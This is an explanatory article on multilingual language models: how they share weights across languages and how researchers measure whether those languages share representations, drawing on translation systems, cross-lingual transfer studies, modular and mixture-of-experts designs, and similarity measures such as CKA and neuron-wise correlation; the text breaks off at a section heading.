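# Multilingual language models as single networks trained on mixed-language text, and what this means for interpreting them

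## What a multilingual language model is and why it is built as one network

A multilingual language model is a single neural network, with one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on text in several languages. Its developers use the same design and training task as for a single-language model and change the text, rather than building separate parts for languages such as French and Hindi. Most new language models are multilingual, as Marone, Weller and colleagues observe in *mmBERT* (2025), because developers want them to be useful to as many people as possible.

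Nobody decides in advance whether a French sentence and its Hindi translation should produce similar activity in such a network, so researchers have to examine the activity to find out.

### How text becomes a prediction

Before text enters a language model, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words usually have their own entry, while the tokenizer splits rarer words into fragments called subwords. A multilingual model uses one vocabulary for all its languages. Lample and Conneau (2019), in *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, built theirs by running byte pair encoding on sentences from all their languages together. This procedure starts with single characters and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours. Some entries, such as digits and proper names, then appear in almost all the languages. Wu and Dredze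 (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, give the example of "DNA", which means much the same in English and Chinese text and has its own entry in the vocabulary of multilingual BERT, an early Google model.

Each vocabulary entry has an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents the token at the input. The embeddings pass through a stack of Transformer layers, each with two main steps. In the first, attention, several "heads" run in parallel. Each head computes how relevant the other tokens are to each token and combines their vectors in proportion to that relevance. In the second step, a small feed-forward network, made of simple units called neurons, transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. Multilingual BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its hidden states are 768 numbers long.

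A token's hidden state depends on its context, which is important when languages share a vocabulary. The token "pain" has the same embedding in an English sentence and in a French one, where it means "bread", so only the surrounding tokens can distinguish the two meanings.

Developers mostly use one of two training tasks, neither of which needs labels or translations. In masked language modelling, the network fills in missing words. Lample and Conneau, following the original BERT recipe, picked 15% of the tokens at random. They replaced most of these with a mask symbol and some with a random token, left the rest of the 15% unchanged, and trained the network to recover the originals from the text on both sides. In causal language modelling, the network predicts each token from the ones before it, which is how chatbots produce text. In both tasks, the network uses the last layer's hidden states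 to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct entry more probable.

After this first round of training, called pretraining, developers usually train the network further on a specific task, which is called fine-tuning. For example, they might fine-tune it on English sentences in which people have marked the names of people and places. If the network can then find names in German without training on any marked German sentences, it shows cross-lingual transfer. Researchers call the transfer "zero-shot" when the training included no examples of the task in the second language.

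### Only the text changes

Multilingual BERT has the same architecture and training procedure as the English BERT, as Wu and Dredze point out, but it is trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages instead of English text. For the more recent mmBERT, Marone and colleagues used the architecture of ModernBERT, an English model, and replaced its tokenizer with a multilingual one. Both models have 110 million parameters outside the embeddings. The larger vocabulary brings mmBERT's total to 307 million, so nearly two thirds of its parameters are in the embeddings.

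The training text consists mostly of separate documents, each in one language. Parallel data (texts paired with their translations) are optional. Lample and Conneau used them in one variant of their model, XLM, by placing an English sentence next to its French translation and masking words in both, so that the network could use either sentence to fill the gaps. Marone and colleagues left out parallel data because the available texts were short and noisy.

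Shared weights are weights that process every language. In the design described here, all the attention heads and feed-forward networks are shared. The embeddings are a slight exception in practice, since the entry for a Thai character is rarely used when the input is Polish, though it is not reserved for Thai.

### How much of each language

English has far more text on the web than Nepali. If developers sampled in proportion to what exists, the network would seldom meet the smaller languages. If they sampled all languages equally, it would go through the small collections over and over. The usual compromise is to raise each language's share of the data to a power below one and then rescale. With pᵢ for the share of language i, its chance of supplying the next batch is

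qᵢ = pᵢ^α / (p₁^α + p₂^α + … + pₙ^α)

If two languages have a 90/10 split and α = 0.7, then 0.9^0.7 is about 0.929 and 0.1^0.7 is about 0.200. Dividing each by their sum, 1.128, gives shares of roughly 82% and 18%. Lower exponents flatten the split further, to 75/25 at 0.5 and about 66/34 at 0.3. Languages keep their natural shares at α = 1 and get equal shares at α = 0.

Lample and Conneau used an exponent of 0.7 for their training batches and 0.5 when building the vocabulary, partly so that words from small languages would not be split into single letters. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) compared several exponents on a model of 100 languages. Higher exponents favoured English and French, lower ones favoured Swahili and Urdu, and 0.3 gave the best overall results.

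A low exponent makes the network repeat text from smaller languages more often. In the 90/10 example at 0.7, the network goes through the smaller collection almost twice for each pass through the larger. If one language has a thousand times as much text as another, the network repeats the smaller collection about 8 times per pass through the larger at an exponent of 0.7, and about 126 times at 0.3. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a sampling method that caps the number of repeats and spreads the rest of the training more evenly over the languages with more text. Marone and colleagues instead changed the mix during training. They began with 60 languages at an exponent of 0.7, went to 110 at 0.5, and included all 1,833 only in the last stretch, at 0.3.

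### From translation to general models

The approach goes back to machine translation. Earlier multilingual translation systems often had a separate encoder for each source language or a separate decoder for each target language (the encoder processes the input sentence, and the decoder writes the output). In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) instead used the architecture of Google's existing system for single language pairs to handle all the languages. They put an artificial token at the start of each input sentence to indicate the target language, but did not mark the source language, which the network had to infer. They added languages by adding data. One benefit they listed was that the method required "no a-priori decisions about how to allocate parameters for different languages".

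That system was a recurrent network, which processes tokens one after another. Transformers have since largely replaced such networks. Unlike later language models, it was trained on sentences with their translations, so its training task required it to connect languages, at least those paired in the data.

Multilingual BERT, which Google released in 2018, was trained without translations or language markers. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) stress in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* that it also had no mechanism to push a sentence and its translation towards similar representations.

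In XLM, Lample and Conneau added language embeddings, an extra input vector for each language that identified which one the network was processing. The successor model, XLM-R, dropped them because Conneau and colleagues reasoned that a model without them would handle code-switching better, where speakers change language in the middle of a sentence. XLM-R was otherwise similar to XLM but larger, with a vocabulary of 250,000 entries. It was trained on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages, without parallel data.

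Later general-purpose models are multilingual in the same way. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a series of models trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, up from 29 in the previous generation. The report attributes the increase to additional multilingual data and describes no language-specific components in the architecture. The largest Qwen3 models use a "mixture of experts", in which the network activates 8 of a layer's 128 sub-networks, or experts, for each token. These experts may specialise during training, but the design does not assign any of them to a language.

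Developers often don't disclose how much of each language they train on. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) note in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* that Qwen3's proportions are undisclosed, and they give the proportions for some open models. BLOOM, an older model covering 46 languages, was trained on 350 billion tokens, about 70% of them non-English. SmolLM3, from 2025, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, only about 12% of them multilingual web text. A small percentage can still mean a lot of exposure, since that 12% is about 1.3 trillion tokens, nearly four times BLOOM's entire training text.

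The mixes disclosed in 2026 vary as widely. *MoTo* (2026), a study of tokenizers, used 40% English, with 4.5% Chinese, 4.2% German and 2.2% Danish among the rest. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports 7.2% German in the first phase of training, a deliberate increase from the 5% multilingual share in the Nemotron 3 Nano recipe it started from. *Marco-MoE* (2026) added nine languages, including Bengali, Kazakh and Greek, only after 4.1 trillion tokens, and cut back English, reasoning and instruction text to make room for them.

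### What developers gain and lose

The simplest reason to build one network is that many separate models would be hard to manage. Google supported more than 100 languages in 2016, and Johnson and colleagues calculated that one model per translation direction would in theory require 100², or 10,000, models. Translating only to and from English would still require over 200. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (Wu, 2022) argues that, for language technology in general, a single system is easier to develop and maintain.

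Languages with little data can also benefit from joint training. Lample and Conneau counted about 100,000 Nepali sentences on Wikipedia and six times as many in Hindi, and the two languages shared more than 80% of their tokens. Training on both gives the network more examples of tokens that Nepali also uses. mmBERT was trained on the smallest languages only in the last 100 billion of some 3 trillion tokens, yet including them roughly doubled its performance in those languages. Marone and colleagues had expected this, arguing that a network that already handles Icelandic should learn Faroese quickly.

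However, languages that share a network may crowd each other out. Johnson and colleagues measured this effect in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human reference translations. The table shows the best and worst results in each of their set-ups, with the separate single-pair system's score first and the shared network's second.

| What one network translated | Best result | Worst result |
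|---|---|---|
| Two languages into English | French→English, 35.50 to 36.77 | Korean→English, 25.42 to 25.47 |
| English into two languages | English→Spanish, 34.50 to 35.40 | English→French, 38.95 to 36.84 |
| Both directions between English and two languages | French→English, 35.50 to 35.93 | English→German, 24.67 to 21.92 |
| Twelve directions | English→Spanish, 34.50 to 34.25 | English→German, 26.43 to 23.15 |

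Translation into English improved in every two-language test. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the network benefited from seeing more English output, and perhaps from similarities between the source languages. Translating from English into several languages was harder, and part of the loss depended on sampling. When they repeated the smaller German dataset until it matched the French one, the English→German score rose from 22.61 to 24.97, while the English→French score fell from 38.16 to 36.84.

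These comparisons put the shared network at a disadvantage because it had no more parameters than a system for a single pair. In the twelve-direction test, it had 255 million parameters, while the separate systems had 3 billion in total, and it scored 5.6% lower on average. With 650 million parameters, it scored 2.5% lower on average, and it scored higher than the single-pair system on German→English. A network of fixed size tends to get worse as developers add languages, but the early results were good enough for Google to use the method in its production service.

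The shared network could also translate between languages that were never paired in its training data. After training on Portuguese-to-English and English-to-Spanish translation, it scored 21.62 when translating Portuguese directly into Spanish. A second network, also trained on the reverse directions, scored 24.75. Translating through English with two separate systems scored higher, at 30.91, and a system trained on Portuguese–Spanish pairs scored 31.50. The second network reached 31.77 after further training on about a tenth of those pairs or less. For Spanish to Japanese, which are unrelated languages, direct translation without training on that pair scored 9.14, compared with 18.00 through English.

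### The transfer of 2019

Translation training connects languages to one another through English. Multilingual BERT's training had no such link, yet two groups found in 2019 that the model transferred well across languages.

Pires and colleagues fine-tuned the model to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. After training on labelled Urdu, which is written in Arabic script, it labelled Hindi, written in Devanagari, with 91% accuracy. Training on Hindi itself gave 97%. Hindi and Urdu are closely related, which favours transfer, but because their scripts differ, the network cannot merely have recognised words it had met during fine-tuning.

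A comparison with English BERT supported the same conclusion. When the task was finding names in text, English BERT's transfer between two languages depended on how many word pieces they shared, and its scores were near zero between languages with different scripts. Multilingual BERT scored between 40 and 70 out of 100 even on language pairs with almost no overlap. English BERT's vocabulary does not explain its poor transfer, because the model did respectably when Pires and colleagues trained and tested it in the same foreign language.

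The transfer was uneven, though. Accuracy in labelling words was 87% from English to Bulgarian, which uses Cyrillic, but 49% from English to Japanese. Word order seems to be part of the reason. Accuracy averaged 82% between languages that put the verb before the object, as English and Bulgarian do, and 67% from those languages to ones that put the verb last. The network also did badly on Hindi spelled in Latin letters, which was mostly absent from its pretraining text.

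Wu and Dredze ran a broader test, with five tasks and 39 languages, always training on English examples. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Multilingual BERT got 82% in English, 74% in Spanish and 50% in Swahili. At finding names, it averaged 74 out of 100 across Dutch, Spanish and German, compared with 67 for the best earlier transfer method and 87 for training in each language itself. In four of the five tasks, it beat methods based on cross-lingual word embeddings, which were built specifically to align words between languages. Lample and Conneau reported a similar result for XLM. Trained without any translated sentence pairs, it averaged 71.5% on the sentence task across 15 languages, slightly above the 70.2% of an earlier system trained on 223 million such pairs.

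The mismatch between these results and the training drew researchers to the design. When the network learns to fill in a missing Hindi word, it is not rewarded for representing Hindi as it represents Urdu or English. In *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze call the transfer surprising for this reason and investigate which properties of the network and of the languages it depends on. Wu, whose dissertation grew out of the 2019 experiments, started from the same puzzle. Johnson and colleagues had already looked for a common representation in plots of their translation network's internal states, but its training data had supplied the connections between languages.

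## What the design fixes and what it leaves to training

The languages in a multilingual model share weights by design, but training determines whether they also share representations. A representation is shared if the same neuron or direction stands for the same content in several languages. A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers in a hidden state.

### One set of coordinates

If a developer trains two separate networks, one on English and one on French, neuron 300 in the first has no particular correspondence to neuron 300 in the second. The numbering is arbitrary, since reordering a layer's neurons together with their weights doesn't change the network's behaviour. To compare the networks, a researcher has to estimate a map from one set of coordinates to the other, and any similarity they find depends partly on how flexible the map is.

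A multilingual model makes this step unnecessary. Neuron 300 in layer 8 has the same incoming and outgoing weights whether the text is English or French, so a researcher can record when it is active in each language. Directions can be compared in the same way. Two languages may still use different neurons, but it makes sense to ask whether they use the same one, which is the main advantage of a single network for interpretability.

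A network trained on both English and French need not process them in the same way, because the tokens reveal the language. Most French tokens are rare in English text, and for those that occur in both, like "pain", the neighbouring tokens usually show which language it is. The network could therefore use one group of coordinates for English and another for French. Each weight matrix could consist of two blocks, one transforming the English coordinates and one the French, with zeros everywhere else. On English text, the French block would only multiply zeros. Formally, all the weights would process both languages, but in effect there would be two monolingual networks side by side. The usual training tasks do not directly penalise this separation.

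### An example in six dimensions

Suppose each of a network's hidden states has six numbers, and there are three concepts, each with one English word and one French word. Let eₖ be the vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The table shows two ways the network could represent the six words.

| Concept | Separated, English | Separated, French | Merged, English | Merged, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
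| dog | e₁ | e₄ | e₁ + e₄ | e₁ + e₅ |
| house | e₂ | e₅ | e₂ + e₄ | e₂ + e₅ |
| bread | e₃ | e₆ | e₃ + e₄ | e₃ + e₅ |

In the separated solution, each language has its own three coordinates. In the merged solution, both languages use coordinates 1 to 3 for the concept, while coordinate 4 marks English and coordinate 5 marks French.

An output layer can work with either solution. It holds a vector for each word and scores the word by multiplying this vector with the hidden state, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results. If each word's output vector equals its hidden state in the table, the correct word scores 1 in the separated solution and the other five score 0. In the merged solution, the correct word scores 2, its translation and the two other words of the same language score 1, and the remaining two score 0. The correct word leads by 1 in both cases. If training makes the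 output weights ten times larger, the correct word gets a probability of 99.98% in the separated solution and 99.99% in the merged one. Good predictions are therefore not enough to tell which solution a network has learned.

A linear probe does distinguish the separated solution from the merged one. The probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Suppose it is trained to identify the concept using only English examples. In the separated solution, coordinates 4 to 6 are always zero in English, so the probe learns nothing about them. French words have zeros in all the other coordinates, so all three concepts get the same score and the probe does no better than chance. In the merged solution, the probe learns to use coordinates 1 to 3 and classifies every French word correctly.

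The two solutions also differ in cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The separated vectors for "dog" and "chien", e₁ and e₄, are perpendicular, so their similarity is 0. The merged vectors have a dot product of 1 and a length of √2 each, so their similarity is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5.

In the merged solution, "dog" and "house" also have a similarity of 0.5, because they share the English marker, so the 0.5 for translations is less impressive than it looks. Halving the language markers would raise the similarity of translations to 0.8 and lower that of "dog" and "house" to 0.2, but the probe would work equally well. The choice of similarity measure therefore matters, as the section on measurement explains.

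### Both outcomes in a translation system

Johnson and colleagues found the first sign that real networks can either share representations across languages or separate them when they examined their translation networks. One was trained to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. They took 74 triples of sentences with the same meaning in the three languages and had the network translate each sentence into the other two, including between Japanese and Korean, a pair it had not trained on. For every step of the 444 translations, they recorded the context vector, a weighted sum of the encoder's states that the decoder uses to choose the next word piece. They then plotted all 9,978 vectors with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances.

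The vectors clustered by meaning. For instance, one cluster contained the translations of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere, from all three source languages.

The result was different for a network trained on Portuguese-to-English and English-to-Spanish translation. When Johnson and colleagues plotted 153 triples, many of the translations from Portuguese directly into Spanish, the untrained pair, formed a large region of their own, while others lay near the translations for trained pairs. Translations in the separate region tended to be worse. The further an untrained translation's vectors were from those of the same sentence in a trained pair, the lower its BLEU score tended to be. The correlation was moderate, at −0.42, and accounted for about 18% of the variation in scores. Distortions in the plot don't affect this correlation, because the researchers measured distances between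 the original vectors of 1,024 numbers.

Both networks had the same basic design, so the difference must come from the languages, the data or the course of training. The evidence comes only from translation networks, whose training data connected the languages. A context vector also depends on the output language.

### Designs with separate parts

Some developers fix part of the separation between languages before training by giving languages their own components. This changes what a researcher can conclude from finding structure that the languages share.

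In *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation*, Lu, Keung and colleagues (2018) gave each language its own encoder and decoder and put a shared layer, the "neural interlingua", between them. This layer turned every sentence, whatever its length, into 50 vectors of 512 numbers, and the decoders received the sentence only in this form.

The common layer alone did not make the network represent sentences in different languages alike. At first, it was trained only on translations between English and five other languages. German sentences went only to the English decoder, and English sentences only to the other decoders, so training gave the network no reason to represent a German sentence like its English translation. Lu and colleagues fixed this by adding an identity task, which trained the network to reproduce sentences in their own language. Without this task, translation between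 French and Russian, a pair not used in training, scored below 1 BLEU.

Johnson and colleagues' Japanese–Korean network had the same gap in its training, since English sentences never shared a target language with Japanese or Korean ones. Its vectors still clustered by meaning, possibly because its languages also shared the encoder and decoder.

Lu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the common layer's output to tell positive from negative English reviews, and it correctly classified 89.2% of German and 91.1% of French reviews. Those scores are only slightly above the 86.7% and 88.5% that always answering "positive" would have achieved, so they are weaker evidence of a common representation than they seem. Translation between untrained language pairs is better evidence, since it requires the common layer to hold a sentence's content in a form that another language's decoder can use.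 But it can't show that ordinary training would lead to such a form, because Lu and colleagues added a task to produce it.

Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, trained X-MOD, a model that shares its attention and feed-forward components across all languages and adds a small module for each language in every layer. The shared part has 270 million parameters, and each language's modules have 7 million. They also trained a baseline in which all languages share one set of modules, so that both models did the same amount of computation per token.

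To transfer a task in X-MOD, researchers fine-tuned the common weights on English with the English modules in place, then replaced these with, say, the Hindi modules. This worked well, so the Hindi modules must produce states that the common weights can use in much the same way as English ones. If Hindi and English used the same direction in the attention layers, that overlap would be a result of training. However, the modules can hold what is specific to each language, and a network without them might not develop the same overlap. Comparing neuron 50 in a Hindi module with neuron 50 in an English module makes no more sense than comparing same-numbered neurons in two separate networks.

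In *Mixture of Languages*, Janeiro, Alastruey and colleagues (2025) gave separate layers to groups of languages rather than to individual languages. To decide which of the 24 layers to split, they took an ordinary multilingual network and trained a classifier on each layer to identify the language. The classifiers were slightly more accurate on the early and late layers, so the team made the first six and last nine layers group-specific and shared the middle nine among all languages. This was a small difference to base a design on, since accuracy varied by only about half a point across layers.

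In the middle layers of such a model, a shared representation is still a finding. A weaker trace of language identity there would be less informative, because those layers were chosen for having one. In the outer layers, a researcher can compare neurons directly within a group but not between groups.

### The curse of multilinguality

The main argument against full sharing is that it lowers quality. Conneau and colleagues found that adding languages to a network of fixed size improved cross-lingual transfer up to a point and then harmed it, which they called the curse of multilinguality. But they kept the number of training steps constant, so each added language also left less training for the others.

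Pfeiffer and colleagues separated the effect of interference between languages from the effect of training less on each one. They trained on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages, once with the same number of steps throughout and once with more steps for the larger sets, so that the model saw as many examples of each of the original 13 languages as it did when trained on those alone. The fully shared baseline got worse as languages were added in both cases, so at least part of the decline came from interference.

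X-MOD kept its performance or improved slightly as the number of languages grew. With 60 languages, it scored 73.5% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 72.5% for the baseline. On finding names in text, it averaged 62.8 compared with the baseline's 58.8, and in Swahili it scored 73.4 compared with 57.2. The baseline scored slightly higher with 13 languages, but most of that gap disappeared when both models trained for twice as long. X-MOD was less stable with 75 languages. Pfeiffer and colleagues attribute this to the 15 newest languages, which had so little text that their modules got few updates.

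X-MOD may do better than the baseline simply because it is bigger, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from separating the languages. With 60 languages, its modules have about 420 million parameters in total, compared with 7 million in the baseline.

Janeiro and colleagues tested both random groups of languages and groups based on language family. With 30 languages, the fully shared network averaged 52.65 across their tasks. Five random groups scored 52.80, even though the grouped model had about 1 billion parameters instead of 560 million. Grouping by language family raised the score to 53.32, so which languages were grouped together mattered more than the number of parameters, although all these differences are small. When they swapped Hebrew and Danish between their groups, classification accuracy fell in both languages.

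With 90 languages, the family groups scored 56.91 and the fully shared network 51.05. The gap is much wider than before, but the larger model also had fewer common layers and ten groups instead of five.

Extra parameters can help a model handle more languages even when no parameters are assigned to particular languages. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained 64 models of different sizes on 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages. Some were dense, meaning that every weight is active for every token, and others had up to 32 experts per layer, with one active at a time. They compared the loss, a measure of prediction error, on the same 12 languages after training on 12 or 200, with equal amounts of text in each of the 12. Going to 200 languages raised the loss by 0.0796 in dense models, 0.0321 with 16 experts and 0.0135 with 32. The increase with 32 experts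 was 83% smaller than in dense models. When they repeated the comparison for one model size with three random starting points, the reduction ranged from 66% to 84%.

The effect also changed during training. In the largest models, the 200-language mix gave better results on the 12 languages at first, but worse results later. Adding experts to the model delayed this reversal.

Longpre and colleagues' *ATLAS* (2025) fits formulas for how loss depends on model size, data and the number of languages, and describes the curse of multilinguality as mild. It estimates that doubling the number of languages increases the part of the loss due to limited model size by about 8% and reduces the part due to limited data by about 3%.

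An average can hide losses in individual languages, though. Dag and colleagues calculated that a model going from 50 to 200 languages needs 1.92 times the computation to regain its old average on the original 50, and that it would still do worse than before on 32 of them.

Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) proved in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* that a merged solution needs very little extra room. A fully separated solution would need room for every concept in every language. They wanted a space in which every language has the same pattern of similarities between concepts, and every word is closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept. Their solution joins a concept vector to a language vector, and is a general form of the merged solution described above. Interference between languages therefore doesn't show that each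 language occupies its own part of the hidden state and the space has run out.

The language vectors only need to be a fixed minimum angle apart, not perpendicular. The number of such vectors that fit into a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed for L languages grows only with the logarithm of L. Some growth is unavoidable because the L versions of any one concept must remain distinguishable. Thirty extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly the number in the world.

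The proof shows that such a space exists, but not that training will find it. It also assumes that all languages express the same concepts, and it leaves out the weights needed to store each language's words and grammar. Bafna and colleagues also ran a small experiment with four-layer networks and up to 100 languages, varying the total amount of training, the balance between languages, and whether they tested all languages or a fixed ten. The structure of the space clearly deteriorated in four of the eight combinations. In the other four, the tested languages generally kept plenty of training text. The curse of multilinguality therefore doesn't prove that a network keeps its languages separate.

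### Language tags

Some networks receive a label for the language, like the target-language token in Johnson and colleagues' system or the language embeddings in XLM. A label makes it easy for the network to treat languages differently, but the words of a sentence usually reveal its language anyway. In the six-dimensional example, a label could supply the e₅ that marks French in the merged solution, or help direct French words to coordinates 4 to 6 in the separated one.

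In XLM, the language label is only an input, and all the weights still process every language. In X-MOD and Mixture of Languages, the label also selects weights by determining which modules or layers the text passes through.

### Experts that specialise by language

In each expert layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router scores every expert using the token's hidden state and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones. The experts may come to specialise by language, so researchers have to measure even how much the languages share weights.

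Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared how the routers in four models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, distributed translated sentences and their English versions over the experts. The distributions were more alike in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. This pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In OLMoE, a mainly English model, it appeared only for a few languages with plenty of data, such as French and Chinese.

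The models tended to understand a language better the more its routing in the middle layers resembled that of English. The routing for Bambara, which the models hardly understood, stayed far from that of English throughout.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, tested what the specialised experts do by blocking them. They found experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that worked mainly for one of the languages studied, prevented the router from choosing them, and gave the model maths problems in that language. The table shows averages over eight languages.

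| Experts blocked | Correct answers | Answers in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| In early layers | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| In middle layers | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| In late layers | 78.4% | 56.9% |

Blocking early experts made the model misread the problems, especially in languages with little training data. In Swahili, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 6.8%. Blocking late experts mainly affected the language of the answer. For French problems, the share of answers in French fell from 88.0% to 3.6%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 86.4% to 88.0%.

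Blocking experts in the middle layers had little effect, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that these layers work independently of language. That may be right, but the effect may also have been small because the middle layers had fewer language-specific experts to block.

Experts specialise more in some models than in others. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares routing for Hebrew and English and counts an expert as specialised if its average routing weight differs enough between the two. In a Nemotron model, 18 of 128 experts specialised in Hebrew, 16 in English and 94 in neither. A Qwen model was more specialised, with 28 experts for Hebrew and 44 for English. These counts probably understate specialisation, because they average routing weights by expert number across all layers, and the same number refers to a different sub-network in each layer.

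Learned routing does not always sort languages usefully. When Janeiro and colleagues replaced their language groups with a learned router, the average score fell to 49.53, below even the fully shared network. In the three languages they checked, English, French and Khmer, the router used all the experts. They had tuned the training settings for the fully shared network, which may have put the router at a disadvantage.

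Routing also shows only which weights a token passes through, not how those weights represent it. A Hebrew expert and an English expert could produce the same direction for the same concept, and a single expert could keep the two languages in separate coordinates, like the matrix with two blocks.

An experiment by Bandarkar and colleagues comes closer to testing the representations. They identified the middle-layer experts that three of the models used most for maths in English, then steered the routers towards these experts for maths problems in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in GPT-OSS. If the other languages had used entirely separate coordinates, steering towards experts chosen for English maths should not have helped. But the gains were small and depended on choosing the right layers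 and settings for each model. Steering slightly outside the middle layers made the results worse.

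## How sharing between languages is measured

Researchers usually measure sharing by running sentences and their translations through a network and recording the hidden states at each layer. Some measures average the hidden states over each sentence's tokens, while others use each token's hidden state separately. Measures also rely on different definitions of sharing, so two of them can give opposite results for the same network.

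### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how a network arranges sentences in one language with how it arranges their translations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) for comparing separately trained networks. Others have since used it to compare languages within one network.

Let X be a table of hidden states for some English sentences, with a row for each sentence and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same table for their French translations. The first step is to subtract each column's mean, so that every neuron averages zero within each language. The second is to take the dot product of every pair of English rows, which gives a new table of how alike the network represents any two English sentences, and to do the same for French. CKA is the cosine similarity between these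 two new tables, with each read as one long vector. A shorter formula gives the same number:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

In the six-dimensional example from the previous section, CKA is 1 for both the merged and the separated solution. After the means are subtracted, each word in either solution has a dot product of 2/3 with itself and −1/3 with each of the other two words in its language. The numerator of the formula is therefore 2 and each factor in the denominator is √2, which gives 2/(√2 × √2) = 1.

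CKA gives the solutions the same score because it doesn't change when one language's hidden states are rotated or mirrored. Moving everything from coordinates 1–3 to coordinates 4–6 is one such change. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because the numbering of neurons in separate networks is arbitrary. They warned against measures that ignore every reversible linear transformation, as some older ones do. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, such a measure gives the same score whatever the network has learned. This is common, for example with a thousand sentences and 4,096 neurons.

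Within a single network, however, rotation matters because the next layer applies its weights without undoing it. A measure that ignores rotation therefore discards the coordinate system that the languages share.

Cosine similarity depends on the directions of the word vectors, so it can distinguish the merged solution from the separated one. If we subtract the mean of the three English words from each English word, and do the same in French, the language markers in the merged solution disappear. "Dog" and "chien" both become (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and their similarity rises from 0.5 to 1. In the separated solution, "chien" becomes (0, 0, 0, 2/3, −1/3, −1/3), so its similarity to "dog" stays at 0. The distances between words within each language are the same in both solutions, so similar geometry is weaker evidence of sharing than common directions.

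Networks can represent different languages similarly without sharing any weights. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that were each trained on a single language and reports a centered kernel alignment (CKA) of 0.81 between the English and French models and 0.64 between the Chinese and Arabic models. Translations describe the same things, which may be enough to give separate networks a similar geometry.

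Two languages can also be visibly separate in a model even when the CKA between them is moderate. In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found that CKA between English and Hindi in multilingual BERT peaked at about 0.56, in layers 6 to 8. In a t-SNE plot of the same model, the two languages formed clearly separate clusters. These results are compatible because CKA subtracts each language's mean, which removes any constant offset between the languages.

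### Comparing neuron by neuron

CKA can also be low when transfer works. Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, trained three versions of XLM-R from scratch on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian. The versions differed only in normalisation, the steps that rescale a network's hidden states. After fine-tuning in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, all three scored 72% in French and 70% to 72% in Bulgarian.

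In two of the versions, CKA between languages was fairly high in every layer. In the third, it dropped to around zero from layer 6 onwards, and did so again when Del and Fishel retrained that version from a different starting point. Yet in those layers, matching sentences by cosine similarity found the right French translation among 10,000 candidates for more than half of the English sentences. Del and Fishel suspect that the low values come from how CKA weights or normalises directions. Directions with more variance count for more, so a few of them can outweigh all the rest. Two related measures with different weightings gave values of about 0.5 to 0.8 for the same layers.

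As an alternative they proposed average neuron-wise correlation (ANC). For each neuron, it takes the correlation r between the neuron's activations on the English sentences and on their translations, drops the sign, and averages over all d neurons:

ANC = (|r₁| + |r₂| + … + |r_d|) / d

ANC only makes sense within one network, where neuron 300 is the same neuron in both languages. In the six-dimensional example, neurons 1 to 3 correlate perfectly in the merged solution. The other three are constant within each language, so their correlations are undefined. If undefined correlations count as 0, ANC is 0.5 for the merged solution and 0 for the separated one.

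Del and Fishel drop the sign because a later layer can reverse a neuron's effect with a negative weight. This reason is weak when languages also share the later layer, since a negative weight that suits French would also apply to English. In *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues keep the sign in their version of the formula.

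Using ANC, Del and Fishel found that the deeper layers of their third model were similar across languages after all. They also applied ANC to XLM-R models of up to 10.7 billion parameters and to XGLM, a family of multilingual models trained to predict the next token. In all of them, the similarity between English and other languages rose in the earlier layers and fell towards the output.

### Measuring how far languages mix

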